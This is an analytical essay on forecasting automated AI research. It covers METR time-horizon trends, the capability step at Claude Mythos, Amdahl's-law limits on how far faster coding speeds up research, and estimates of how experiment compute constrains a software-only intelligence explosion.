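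In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), Thomas Kwa showed that the AI Futures Project's forecast depends heavily on whether time-horizon doublings speed up. Changing the parameter that controls this, one of 33 in the model, could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizons were too poorly defined to pin that parameter down and suggested estimating more directly how much AI helps researchers.

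Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. The share of AI research that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. On one of the settings Kwa considered plausible, a 20-fold increase in effective compute takes this share from 50% to 73%. Another 20-fold increase takes it to 88%, and another to 95%. It never reaches 100%, and Kwa deliberately ruled out faster-than-exponential growth in capability unless compute or staff grew that fast too. The median forecast was still that AI would be able to do 99% of the work by 2032. Near-complete automation within a few years therefore doesn't require an infinite time horizon or a jump in ability. (Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier for other reasons.)

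### The step at Claude Mythos

The best candidate for an actual jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, but METR's chart could not show whether it was one. When METR added an early version of the model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of its tasks was longer than 30 hours, so it had no good way to tell a 40-hour horizon from a 400-hour one.

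The other evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic calculates its own version, on which its models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points above Opus 4.6, which was two months older. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken about six months, so the model arrived about four months early. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, with no significant help from AI. Its next public model, Opus 4.7, was back on the old trend.

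With so few models, it is hard to tell whether this was a one-off step, which would raise the line without changing its slope, or the start of faster growth. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6.

When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data look much more like an increase in the rate of progress than a single step. A step at Mythos can't explain why the later models keep moving further from the old trend. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that from the public models alone, one could reasonably see a single step at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress.

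This also shows how the public can see a jump when there was none inside the company. A company may train several models between releases, use each of them privately, and release only the last, so outsiders see all of that progress at once. A company can also hide a real jump by holding back its best model. Outsiders still have only part of the evidence on Anthropic, which redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

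Large gains between models have continued. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which had not yet been released, "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". But METR based this mainly on one task, training a small language model as fast as possible on a budget, and on information from Anthropic. It is hard to say how many months of progress such a step represents.

### Passing tests and writing usable code

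Time horizons would be a poor guide to superhuman coding if models were learning to pass automatic tests without writing code that anyone wants to use. A software project's maintainers decide whether to merge a proposed change into the main code. They may reject a change that passes the tests if it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. In March 2026, researchers asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real software problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half, according to METR's *Notes*.

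In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. A superhuman coder would need to score far higher. The benchmark is too new to show whether AI's ability to write mergeable code is improving smoothly.

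Models also do worse on ordinary work than their time horizons suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the time horizons METR's chart would imply for equally capable models. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

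Some of this gap is to be expected, because Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from the Epoch index rather than measured directly by METR, and employees who know a project finish tasks faster than METR's contractors do. These differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the slower growth continues, ability on real work is rising more gradually than METR's chart suggests, which makes a sudden arrival of superhuman coding less likely.

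Kinniment and colleagues tried to test some of this messier work. On their coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people they tested. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful to them, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

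A result of zero doesn't show how close the models came. Their designs could improve for a year and still not be worth using, and then several could become useful at once. That would look like a jump in ability, even if the designs had improved steadily.

### A bend, with the top of the scale missing

Public data on coding ability fit an exponential that became steeper around 2024 and has stayed roughly that steep since. They show no jump large enough to count as a threshold in the literal sense. Results from Anthropic's internal models suggest that the curve has steepened again since late 2025, but on an index broader than coding alone. The case for a coming break in the trend rests mostly on the infinite-horizon argument, and such a break could be an artifact of the scale, with no matching jump in the work AI can do.

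The coding milestones lie in a range of task lengths that METR can no longer measure well. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work, even if nobody failed. Doing the same for fifty year-long tasks would take 100 person-years. METR could hire 100 people and finish in a year, but on the current trend the best models' horizons would have grown tenfold by then.

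## From faster coding to faster research

Even if coding ability rises smoothly, research could speed up sharply as coding nears full automation. Whether it does depends on how much of the research cycle is coding and whether a company can change the rest of the cycle to take advantage of very fast coding.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. The other parts take as long as before and soon account for most of the running time. The same is true of any job whose steps follow one another:

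overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that improved, and s is how many times faster that part now is.

Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project, and an AI makes the coding 100 times faster, as Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a superhuman coder (SC) would. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of its original time, which makes it 1.98 times faster. If coding took no time, the project would be 2 times faster.

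In practice, AI takes over coding gradually. Let f be the share of coding that AI does, and assume that AI does its share instantly while people do the rest at their usual speed. Coding is then 1/(1 − f) times as fast.

| Share of coding automated | Coding speed-up | Research speed-up if coding took half the time | Research speed-up if coding took 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
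| 50% | 2 | 1.33 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.82 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.98 | 9.2 |
| 100% | no limit | 2 | 10 |

If coding took half of a research project's time before automation, automating 99% of the coding instead of 90% makes coding ten times faster but the whole project only 9% faster. In a 40-hour project with 20 hours of coding, automating the first 90% saves 18 hours, and going on to 99% saves another 1.8 hours.

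The last column shows that the final stretch of automation would almost double research speed if coding took up nearly all of a project. But project time here includes everything that delays a result, and Kokotajlo and Lifland listed several things that an SC would hardly speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run, discussing the results and deciding what to do next.

People may also need to check what the AI writes. If reviewing code takes a tenth as long as writing it, coding can't become more than ten times faster, however good the AI is. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) suggests that a surge in AI research could burden people with checking, as OpenAI's release of AI-generated mathematics did in October. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

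### Some tasks are much harder to automate

A single figure for the automated share hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do the work that the company's researchers give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 23% of tasks without human help in March and 46% in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also depended on the type of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

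These percentages don't measure the share of coding that is automated, because they cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so The Rundown AI cautions that some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. But an agent can save time without finishing a job alone. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours. Someone who spends 15 minutes helping with a job that would have taken six hours still saves most of that time.

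Differences between types of work greatly affect overall speed. An engineer might spend half the week monitoring training runs and half writing serving code. If agents take over 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the serving code, 48% of the work is left, so the engineer is about 2.1 times faster. Serving code now makes up 78% of the remaining work. Automating the rest of the monitoring would make the engineer only 2.7 times faster than at the start, while raising the automated share of serving code to 79% instead would make them 4.8 times faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes the same problem at OpenAI, where tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' workloads.

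This unevenness also makes a surge in coding speed less likely. Coding becomes 100 times faster only if AI can do almost all of every kind of coding. Suppose AI fully automates the kinds that take up 90% of coding time but can do only 25% of the rest. Coding is then about 13 times faster, and any further gain must come from automating more of the coding that AI does worst.

### Getting more from each experiment

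Amdahl's law limits the speed-up as long as people keep doing the same steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that a company with an SC would work differently, using vast amounts of cheap engineering labour to get more out of its experiment compute. They estimated that an SC would make software progress about five times faster, well above the limit of two in the earlier example.

Kokotajlo and Lifland first described how a company works without a superhuman coder (SC). Most of its computing power goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does perhaps one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to test and debug its code. While one team is writing code, the chips are running another team's experiments. They then estimated how much five changes would affect the speed of research.

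| Change | Multiplies speed by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the best project | 1.5 to 3 | A team that codes very quickly can start its next experiment almost as soon as the last one ends |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | Teams find cheaper tests and do more of the research that needs little compute |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | AI finds bugs before a run starts, watches the run, and stops it once the result is clear |
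| Richer experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | Each experiment can test more variables or rule out more alternative explanations |
| Loss of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | Copies of the same AI have the same blind spots |

Together these came to 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. The forecasters settled on 5 but stressed that this was a guess. They thought the true figure might be higher because an SC would also help somewhat with choosing experiments and could build better training environments. It might be lower if they had missed bottlenecks.

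Concentrating compute has the largest effect, but that effect depends on fast coding. Suppose a team spends a day coding and then a day running an experiment on a fifth of the available chips. If it gets all the chips, the experiment takes a fifth of a day. The cycle drops from 2 days to 1.2, so five times the compute makes the team only 1.7 times faster. If coding takes no time, the extra chips make the team five times faster.

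In this example, the benefit of having more chips grows gradually as AI does more of the coding. When AI does half of the coding, the team is 2.1 times as fast with all the chips as with a fifth of them. The ratio rises to 3.7 when AI does 90% of the coding and 4.8 when it does 99%.

The company as a whole gains less than the favoured team, because the other four teams have to stop. If all five projects were equally valuable, making one of them five times faster and pausing the rest would gain nothing. For the company to gain a factor of 1.5 to 3, the best project would have to account for 30% to 60% of the total value. (This ignores one benefit of running experiments in sequence, which is that each result can help the team choose the next experiment.)

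Reorganising the company need not cause a jump either. Suppose the best project accounts for 30% of the value. Giving it all the chips becomes the better choice when AI does about 86% of the coding, but only slightly better at first. The advantage then grows to a factor of 1.5 as AI takes over the rest. A company that is slow to change its habits could see a more sudden gain when it finally does. Fortune reported in September that most users at OpenAI were still hesitant with agents and only a few were comfortable running many at once. By October, according to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of researchers there were running at least four at once at their daily peak.

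Some of the other gains don't require an SC. OpenAI's agents already succeed at most of the monitoring tasks that researchers give them, and monitoring is one of the main ways to reduce waste. A company can also use AI to check experiments for bugs long before AI can write all of its code. If these gains arrive early, less of the fivefold speed-up will arrive with the SC.

### Is fivefold too high?

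The range of 3.4 to 10 is too narrow if the estimates share a common error. You can reproduce it almost exactly by treating the five factors as independent, so that an overestimate of one tends to cancel an underestimate of another. But if extra engineering is a poor substitute for compute, then concentrating compute, shrinking experiments and reducing waste would probably all help less than expected. The total is 1.9 with every factor at the bottom of its range and 18 with every factor at the top.

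The factors also overlap. Stopping a run early both reduces waste and makes the experiment smaller, so it is easy to count the same saving twice. Richer experiments may need more compute, which would cancel some of the gain from smaller ones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland found a reason for doubt themselves when they used the same method for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They took the fivefold speed-up from an SC and multiplied it by seven more factors:

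- 1.5 to 3 for concentrating compute further
- 1.5 to 3 for better debugging and early stopping
- 1.5 to 3 for even smaller experiments
- 1.1 to 1.5 for even richer experiments
- 2 to 8 for better research taste from having more AI researchers
- 1.5 to 5 for better research taste from having more skilled ones
- 0.3 to 1 for loss of diversity

The result was 417, which they thought was too high. They preferred two other methods, which drew on small surveys of researchers. These gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25.

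In the first of these methods, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that every researcher became 30 times faster. They estimated that a shortage of compute would limit the resulting gain in progress to sevenfold. Having 30 times as many researchers would triple that gain, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then subtracted 5% to 75% for loss of diversity.

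The second method used an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked to imagine that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. On average, they thought AI progress would be about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to estimate the speedup in software progress alone, since about half of progress at the time came from growth in training compute. They then multiplied by 2.5, again to account for every copy being as good as the best researcher.

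Double counting probably explains part of the gap between 417 and 25. The SC estimate already includes a gain from less waste, and the SAR estimate adds another from debugging and early stopping. At the middle of their ranges, these two factors multiply to 3.3. For both to be right, better engineering would have to get the same results from less than a third of the experiment compute, even without making experiments smaller.

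People also seem to give higher answers when they estimate each factor separately. The employees in the earlier survey separately estimated the effects of better debugging, smaller experiments and so on. These estimates typically multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer of five. If the SC estimate is too high by the same proportion, 5.8 becomes about 2. This correction is rough because only five people took part and the survey asked about copying whole researchers. But it suggests that an SC is more likely to speed up software progress by a factor of two to five than by more than five.

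### Newman's objection

Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* was mainly about the forecast's much larger speed-ups for later milestones, from 25x for an SAR to 2,000x for superintelligence. He doubted these figures because Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to answer this objection in advance. They imagined an AI that was far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. If carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster, Amdahl's law would limit how quickly a company could get through its experiments, but progress could still more than double because the company would learn more from each one.

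This is a better defence of the SAR estimate than of the SC estimate, because an SC is better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. Newman expected skill at choosing experiments to arrive well after skill at carrying them out. He also doubted that better choices could make up for every slow activity.

One reader suggested that Amdahl's law might favour AI, since AI could be good at the things that make human research slow. Newman replied with an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at another 40, but is little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can't become more than 100 times faster.

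Another reply pointed out that an AI with only human-level skill at those ten activities could still do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit to 3,000. Newman answered that speed helps little when an AI is bad at something. A huge number of fast AIs that choose poor experiments might not be worth much.

For an SAR, the definition largely settles this dispute, because an AI with such a weakness would not count as one. For an SC, Greenblatt accepted in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that the variety of tasks could limit the speed-up, though he wasn't sure it would make much difference to the overall forecast. He thought Newman should have focused on compute. He expected that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all working 1,000 times faster than people, would speed up mathematics by more than 1,000 times. Mathematics also involves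 many kinds of task, but pure mathematics needs hardly any computing power. AI research does need it, so the same number of copies might spend much of their time waiting for chips.

### How much help comes before the milestone?

Forecasters who agree on how much a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up research can still disagree about how much AI will speed it up before then. The SC milestone is a threshold if most of the speed-up comes around the time the SC arrives, but one point on a gradual curve if most of it comes early.

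The table below compares three possibilities. In each, AI makes software progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and five times as fast when an SC arrives. In the first, this multiplier grows by the same percentage with each step towards the SC. In the second, only the part that AI adds, the multiplier minus one, grows this way. In the third, the multiplier stays at 1.1 until the SC arrives. The last row shows how long it would take to make as much progress as people would make in four years without AI, ignoring diminishing returns.

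| Share of the way to an SC | Whole multiplier grows steadily | AI's added part grows steadily | Sudden step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| SC arrives | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time taken | 1.9 years | 2.4 years | 3.6 years |

In the first case, AI speeds up the work throughout, so an SC arrives almost twice as soon as in the third. Other things being equal, someone who expects AI's help to grow gradually should therefore expect an SC sooner, and a less abrupt change when it arrives, than someone who expects a sudden step.

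The first column uses the method that one of the April 2025 forecasts used because of a bug, and the second uses the method the forecasters intended. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gives even less early speed-up than the intended method, so the bug accounts for only about half of the difference between the old and new models.

The new treatment of AI help added two years to the SC forecast, partly because of lower early speed-ups and partly from accounting for diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of research and then stopped improving, software efficiency would keep growing twice as fast forever. In reality, the benefit should fade unless AI keeps getting more helpful.

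Amdahl's law gives some reason to expect much of the gain from automating coding to come before coding is fully automated. In the example where coding takes half of the time, automating 50% of it gives a third of the eventual gain in research speed, and automating 90% gives more than four-fifths. But this calculation doesn't show how quickly the automated share rises as AI becomes more capable. If AI became able to do many coding tasks at about the same time, the speed-up could still happen quickly.

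Similar assumptions affect forecasts of what happens after the milestone. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that, unless the first SC was already an SAR, people working without AI would probably need about four years to get from one to the other. If the multiplier rises steadily from 5 to 25, those four years of work take about five months. If it rises from 2 to 25, they take about nine months. But if the multiplier stays at its starting value until an SAR arrives, they take almost ten months at 5 and two years at 2. Much of the forecast takeoff's speed therefore comes from assuming that AI's help keeps growing quickly after coding is fully automated, when further gains have to come from other parts of research.

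## Experiment compute as a limit

A superhuman coder (SC) could write the code for thousands of experiments a day, but the company would still need chips to run them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents this objection as an exchange between a sceptic and an optimist. The sceptic points out that researchers must test ideas to learn which ones work, and tests take compute. The optimist replies that AI workers would waste less compute, and that once they had removed all the waste, research would continue at the new, faster pace. The sceptic answers that research would slow down again, because good ideas get harder to find and each one takes more experiments than the last, while the number of chips is fixed.

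How soon a company reaches this limit depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute.

### A formula for the limit

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, L is research labour and C is experiment compute, all measured relative to today. The number α is the weight on labour, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ.

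If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on progress however much labour the company adds. At σ = 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for each car. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, the formula becomes L^α × C^(1 − α), and every doubling of labour raises speed by the same percentage, with no ceiling.

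Suppose compute stays at today's level, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.4. If labour grows tenfold, L^ρ is 10^−0.4, or about 0.4. The compute term is 1, so the average of the two is 0.7. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives about 2.4, so ten times the labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast. A hundred times the labour makes it 3.9 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 0.5^−2.5, or about 5.7 times.

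| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |

The top row shows Amdahl's law. When ρ is −1, the formula gives the same figures as the example in which coding took half of a project's time. Higher values of ρ describe a company that can reorganise its research to use more labour and less compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland expected.

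The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight on compute, although forecasters argue mostly about ρ. With ρ at −0.4, cutting α from 50% to 25% raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 32.

### Do estimates from factories apply?

Researchers at Epoch AI, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, have argued that the limit is tight. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. A 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4. At that value, Epoch AI expected any explosion driven by software alone to end before efficiency improved tenfold.

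Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's reply, wasn't sure how Epoch AI had reached that figure, but he calculated that a ρ of −0.4 would cap the speed of software progress at about six times today's. He had heard that other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. He then gave seven reasons, some much stronger than others, to expect a looser limit in AI research.

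The weakest objections are that ρ is hard to estimate and that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Both points are true and make the factory estimates less reliable, but they don't show that the estimates are too low. The same objections apply to any other value of ρ, including the one Davidson prefers.

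Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because businesses need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson thinks fast AI workers might do this in days or weeks. But finding ways to do AI research with less compute is itself AI research, and may need experiments too. Davidson adds that unlimited AI workers could in principle replace experiments completely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though he accepts that this is impractical. It would also take far more compute than running the experiments, because the AI workers themselves run on chips.

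A better reason is that the factory estimates cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. This matters a lot for takeoff as a whole, but less for an SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former AI company researchers how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best person instead of its median one. The median answer was about six times. But an SC doesn't have to be good at choosing experiments, which accounted for a factor of 3.25, leaving a factor of just under two for everything else.

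AI companies need compute to run experiments, but if better algorithms make software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. However, the useful experiments may be those close in size to the company's largest models, which keep growing. Davidson points out that experiments of this kind have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence that research can continue without many of these experiments, but weaker evidence about how much they would help, since AI companies were also hiring rapidly, which could have hidden the effect of running fewer. And when an SC first arrives, the company has only the algorithms it already had, so efficiency gains can't raise the initial speed-up.

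Davidson bases his own estimate of ρ mainly on how much unlimited labour could speed up research. He finds a cap below 10 times implausible, which rules out values of ρ below about −0.3, and he doubts that the cap is below 30 times, which would rule out values below −0.2. He expects savings of the kinds Kokotajlo and Lifland listed, along with better ideas and the chance to optimise every part of the system. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such options. But the survey of AI company employees suggested that people give higher answers when they go through such a list item by item, so Davidson may have set the cap too high. He thinks a sceptic could reasonably accept a low cap.

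He gives most weight to the argument that a company needs only one good way around the limit. It might extrapolate from tiny experiments, collect better data, or improve the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. The sceptic is right only if all of these run short of compute, which is a strong claim, though a route that needs little compute could still run out of easy gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress. But improving data can take compute too. Denain and Wu, describing how AI companies use their chips, list generating artificial data among the costs of developing a model.

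Davidson concluded that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He put the chance of a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute within a year, with no new hardware, at 10% to 40%. He also thought that the exact value of ρ within his range would matter little at first, while AI multiplied research labour by 10 to 1,000. This is right for a tenfold increase in labour, where the formula gives 2.8 if ρ is −0.2 and 3.2 if ρ is 0. But for a 1,000-fold increase it gives 10 and 32, so even someone who accepts Davidson's range could be wrong by a factor of three.

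### What AI companies bought

AI companies' spending is more relevant than data from factories. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company should buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace one with the other, but hardly any more if it needs them in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this idea to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, from 2014 to 2024, each cover one company in one year.

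They had to piece the data together. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from company accounts where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job adverts and salary websites. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They had no figures for research compute, so they estimated it from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

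The first version of the model treats compute as the formula above does and gives a σ of 2.58, which means compute per employee grows about sixfold when wages double relative to the price of compute. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for unreliable data, so the estimate is well above 1. If the estimate is right, labour can easily replace compute and there is no ceiling.

The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well results from smaller experiments carry over. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the standard error is 0.18 (0.42 allowing for unreliable data), so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour would achieve nothing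 without more experiments.

Both answers rest on the fact that compute took up a growing share of the companies' research spending over the decade. In the first version, the input is a unit of compute, which was getting much cheaper relative to wages. A company spends a growing share on an input that is getting cheaper when it can use that input in place of labour. In the second version, the input is a near-frontier experiment, which was getting more expensive relative to wages because the largest models were growing so quickly. A company spends a growing share on an input whose price is rising when it can't manage without it.

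Whitfill and Wu don't say that either version is clearly right. The first has somewhat better data. An argument for the second is that adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if the first is correct.

The assumed ratio is a serious problem for the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as the paper acknowledges. That makes it hard to learn from the data how companies would respond if the number did change. The assumption also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, so the model's very close fit to the data is partly automatic. The true ratio could easily have changed. Denain and Wu (the same Wu) describe the final training run as only the last step of a long, expensive process that includes experiments at many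 scales and models that the company never releases.

Whitfill and Wu list other weaknesses. Their data cover only four companies over a few years, and much of the variation comes from all of the companies scaling up at once. The companies' decisions may have affected prices as well as responded to them. The model also treats all labour as equally good, so, like the factory estimates, it can't show what effect smarter or faster workers would have. The study is useful as a warning that the answer depends on what counts as compute, but neither estimate deserves much weight.

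A later paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), assumes an answer to this question. It models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, in a way that rules out a software-only explosion. It concludes that if compute growth slows, growth in time horizons will slow proportionally. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which fits the model. But because they grew together, we can't tell from this record what would happen if labour surged while compute stayed constant.

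### Polls and rules of thumb

Another approach is to ask researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls for their takeoff forecast. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times as much compute would make research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast, probably closer to 2. When six AI safety researchers answered a similar question on Slack, their median answer was 1.18 times as fast. The six also said that with a tenth of their compute, they would work at 60% of their current speed.

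These researchers probably use less compute than those at the leading companies, so Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%. They then extrapolated that a thirtieth of the compute would leave 22% of the speed. Researchers working 30 times faster would have a thirtieth of the usual compute for each hour of work as they experience it, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied 30 by 0.22 to get 6.6, or roughly their sevenfold estimate.

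In the Slack answers, losing compute hurts more than gaining it helps, as one would expect from complements. Fitting the formula to the two medians gives a ρ of about −0.6, even lower than the manufacturing figure. But the weight on compute is only about 12%, so the ceiling is nearly 40. Six people's guesses can't settle the matter, but they show that a strongly negative ρ need not mean a low ceiling.

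In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains his rule that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This Cobb–Douglas formula has no ceiling, but he means it only for changes of less than about 30-fold. He is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, with either labour or compute having the larger one.

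| Labour uplift | Software progress if labour's exponent is 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 11 |

Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Doubling the overall rate of progress would therefore take a labour uplift of about 5.3-fold with his central exponents, or 3.7-fold or 21-fold with the alternatives. Even if everyone agreed on how much AI was helping staff at AI companies, those companies could be very close to doubling the rate of progress or a long way from it.

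The central figures agree well with other guesses. For a 30-fold uplift, Greenblatt's rule gives a 6.5-fold speedup in research progress, almost the same as Kokotajlo and Lifland's 6.6. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that research progress would double when researchers' uplift reached about 3.5, as it does under Greenblatt's rule. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Greenblatt describes his rule as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, and forecasters in this small field read one another's work.

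His rule also shows how much the 5% limit in the SC definition matters. If AI coders take 5% of the chips that would otherwise run experiments, progress slows by about 2%, a small loss for a large gain in labour, but taking half of the chips slows it by 27%.

### Do better algorithms loosen the limit?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. The same day, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had generally assumed the figure was higher. McCandlish expects that progress may speed up further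 as AI takes on more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

These figures are for training compute, so they don't show that experiment compute is not much of a limit. A company can train a fairly small model after using a lot of compute to find out how to train it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that pays for serving customers, and the share that goes to experiments isn't public. Still, the better algorithms appeared while the company was buying chips very quickly, so they don't show what it could have discovered without those chips.

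The growth in spending also means that no leading company has yet faced the situation in the formula's example, where labour grows and compute doesn't. If both inputs grow fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast whatever the value of ρ. A company whose compute grew as fast as its AI labour would never approach the ceiling. Because compute has been growing alongside AI labour, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration, and Tadepalli and METR disagree about this.

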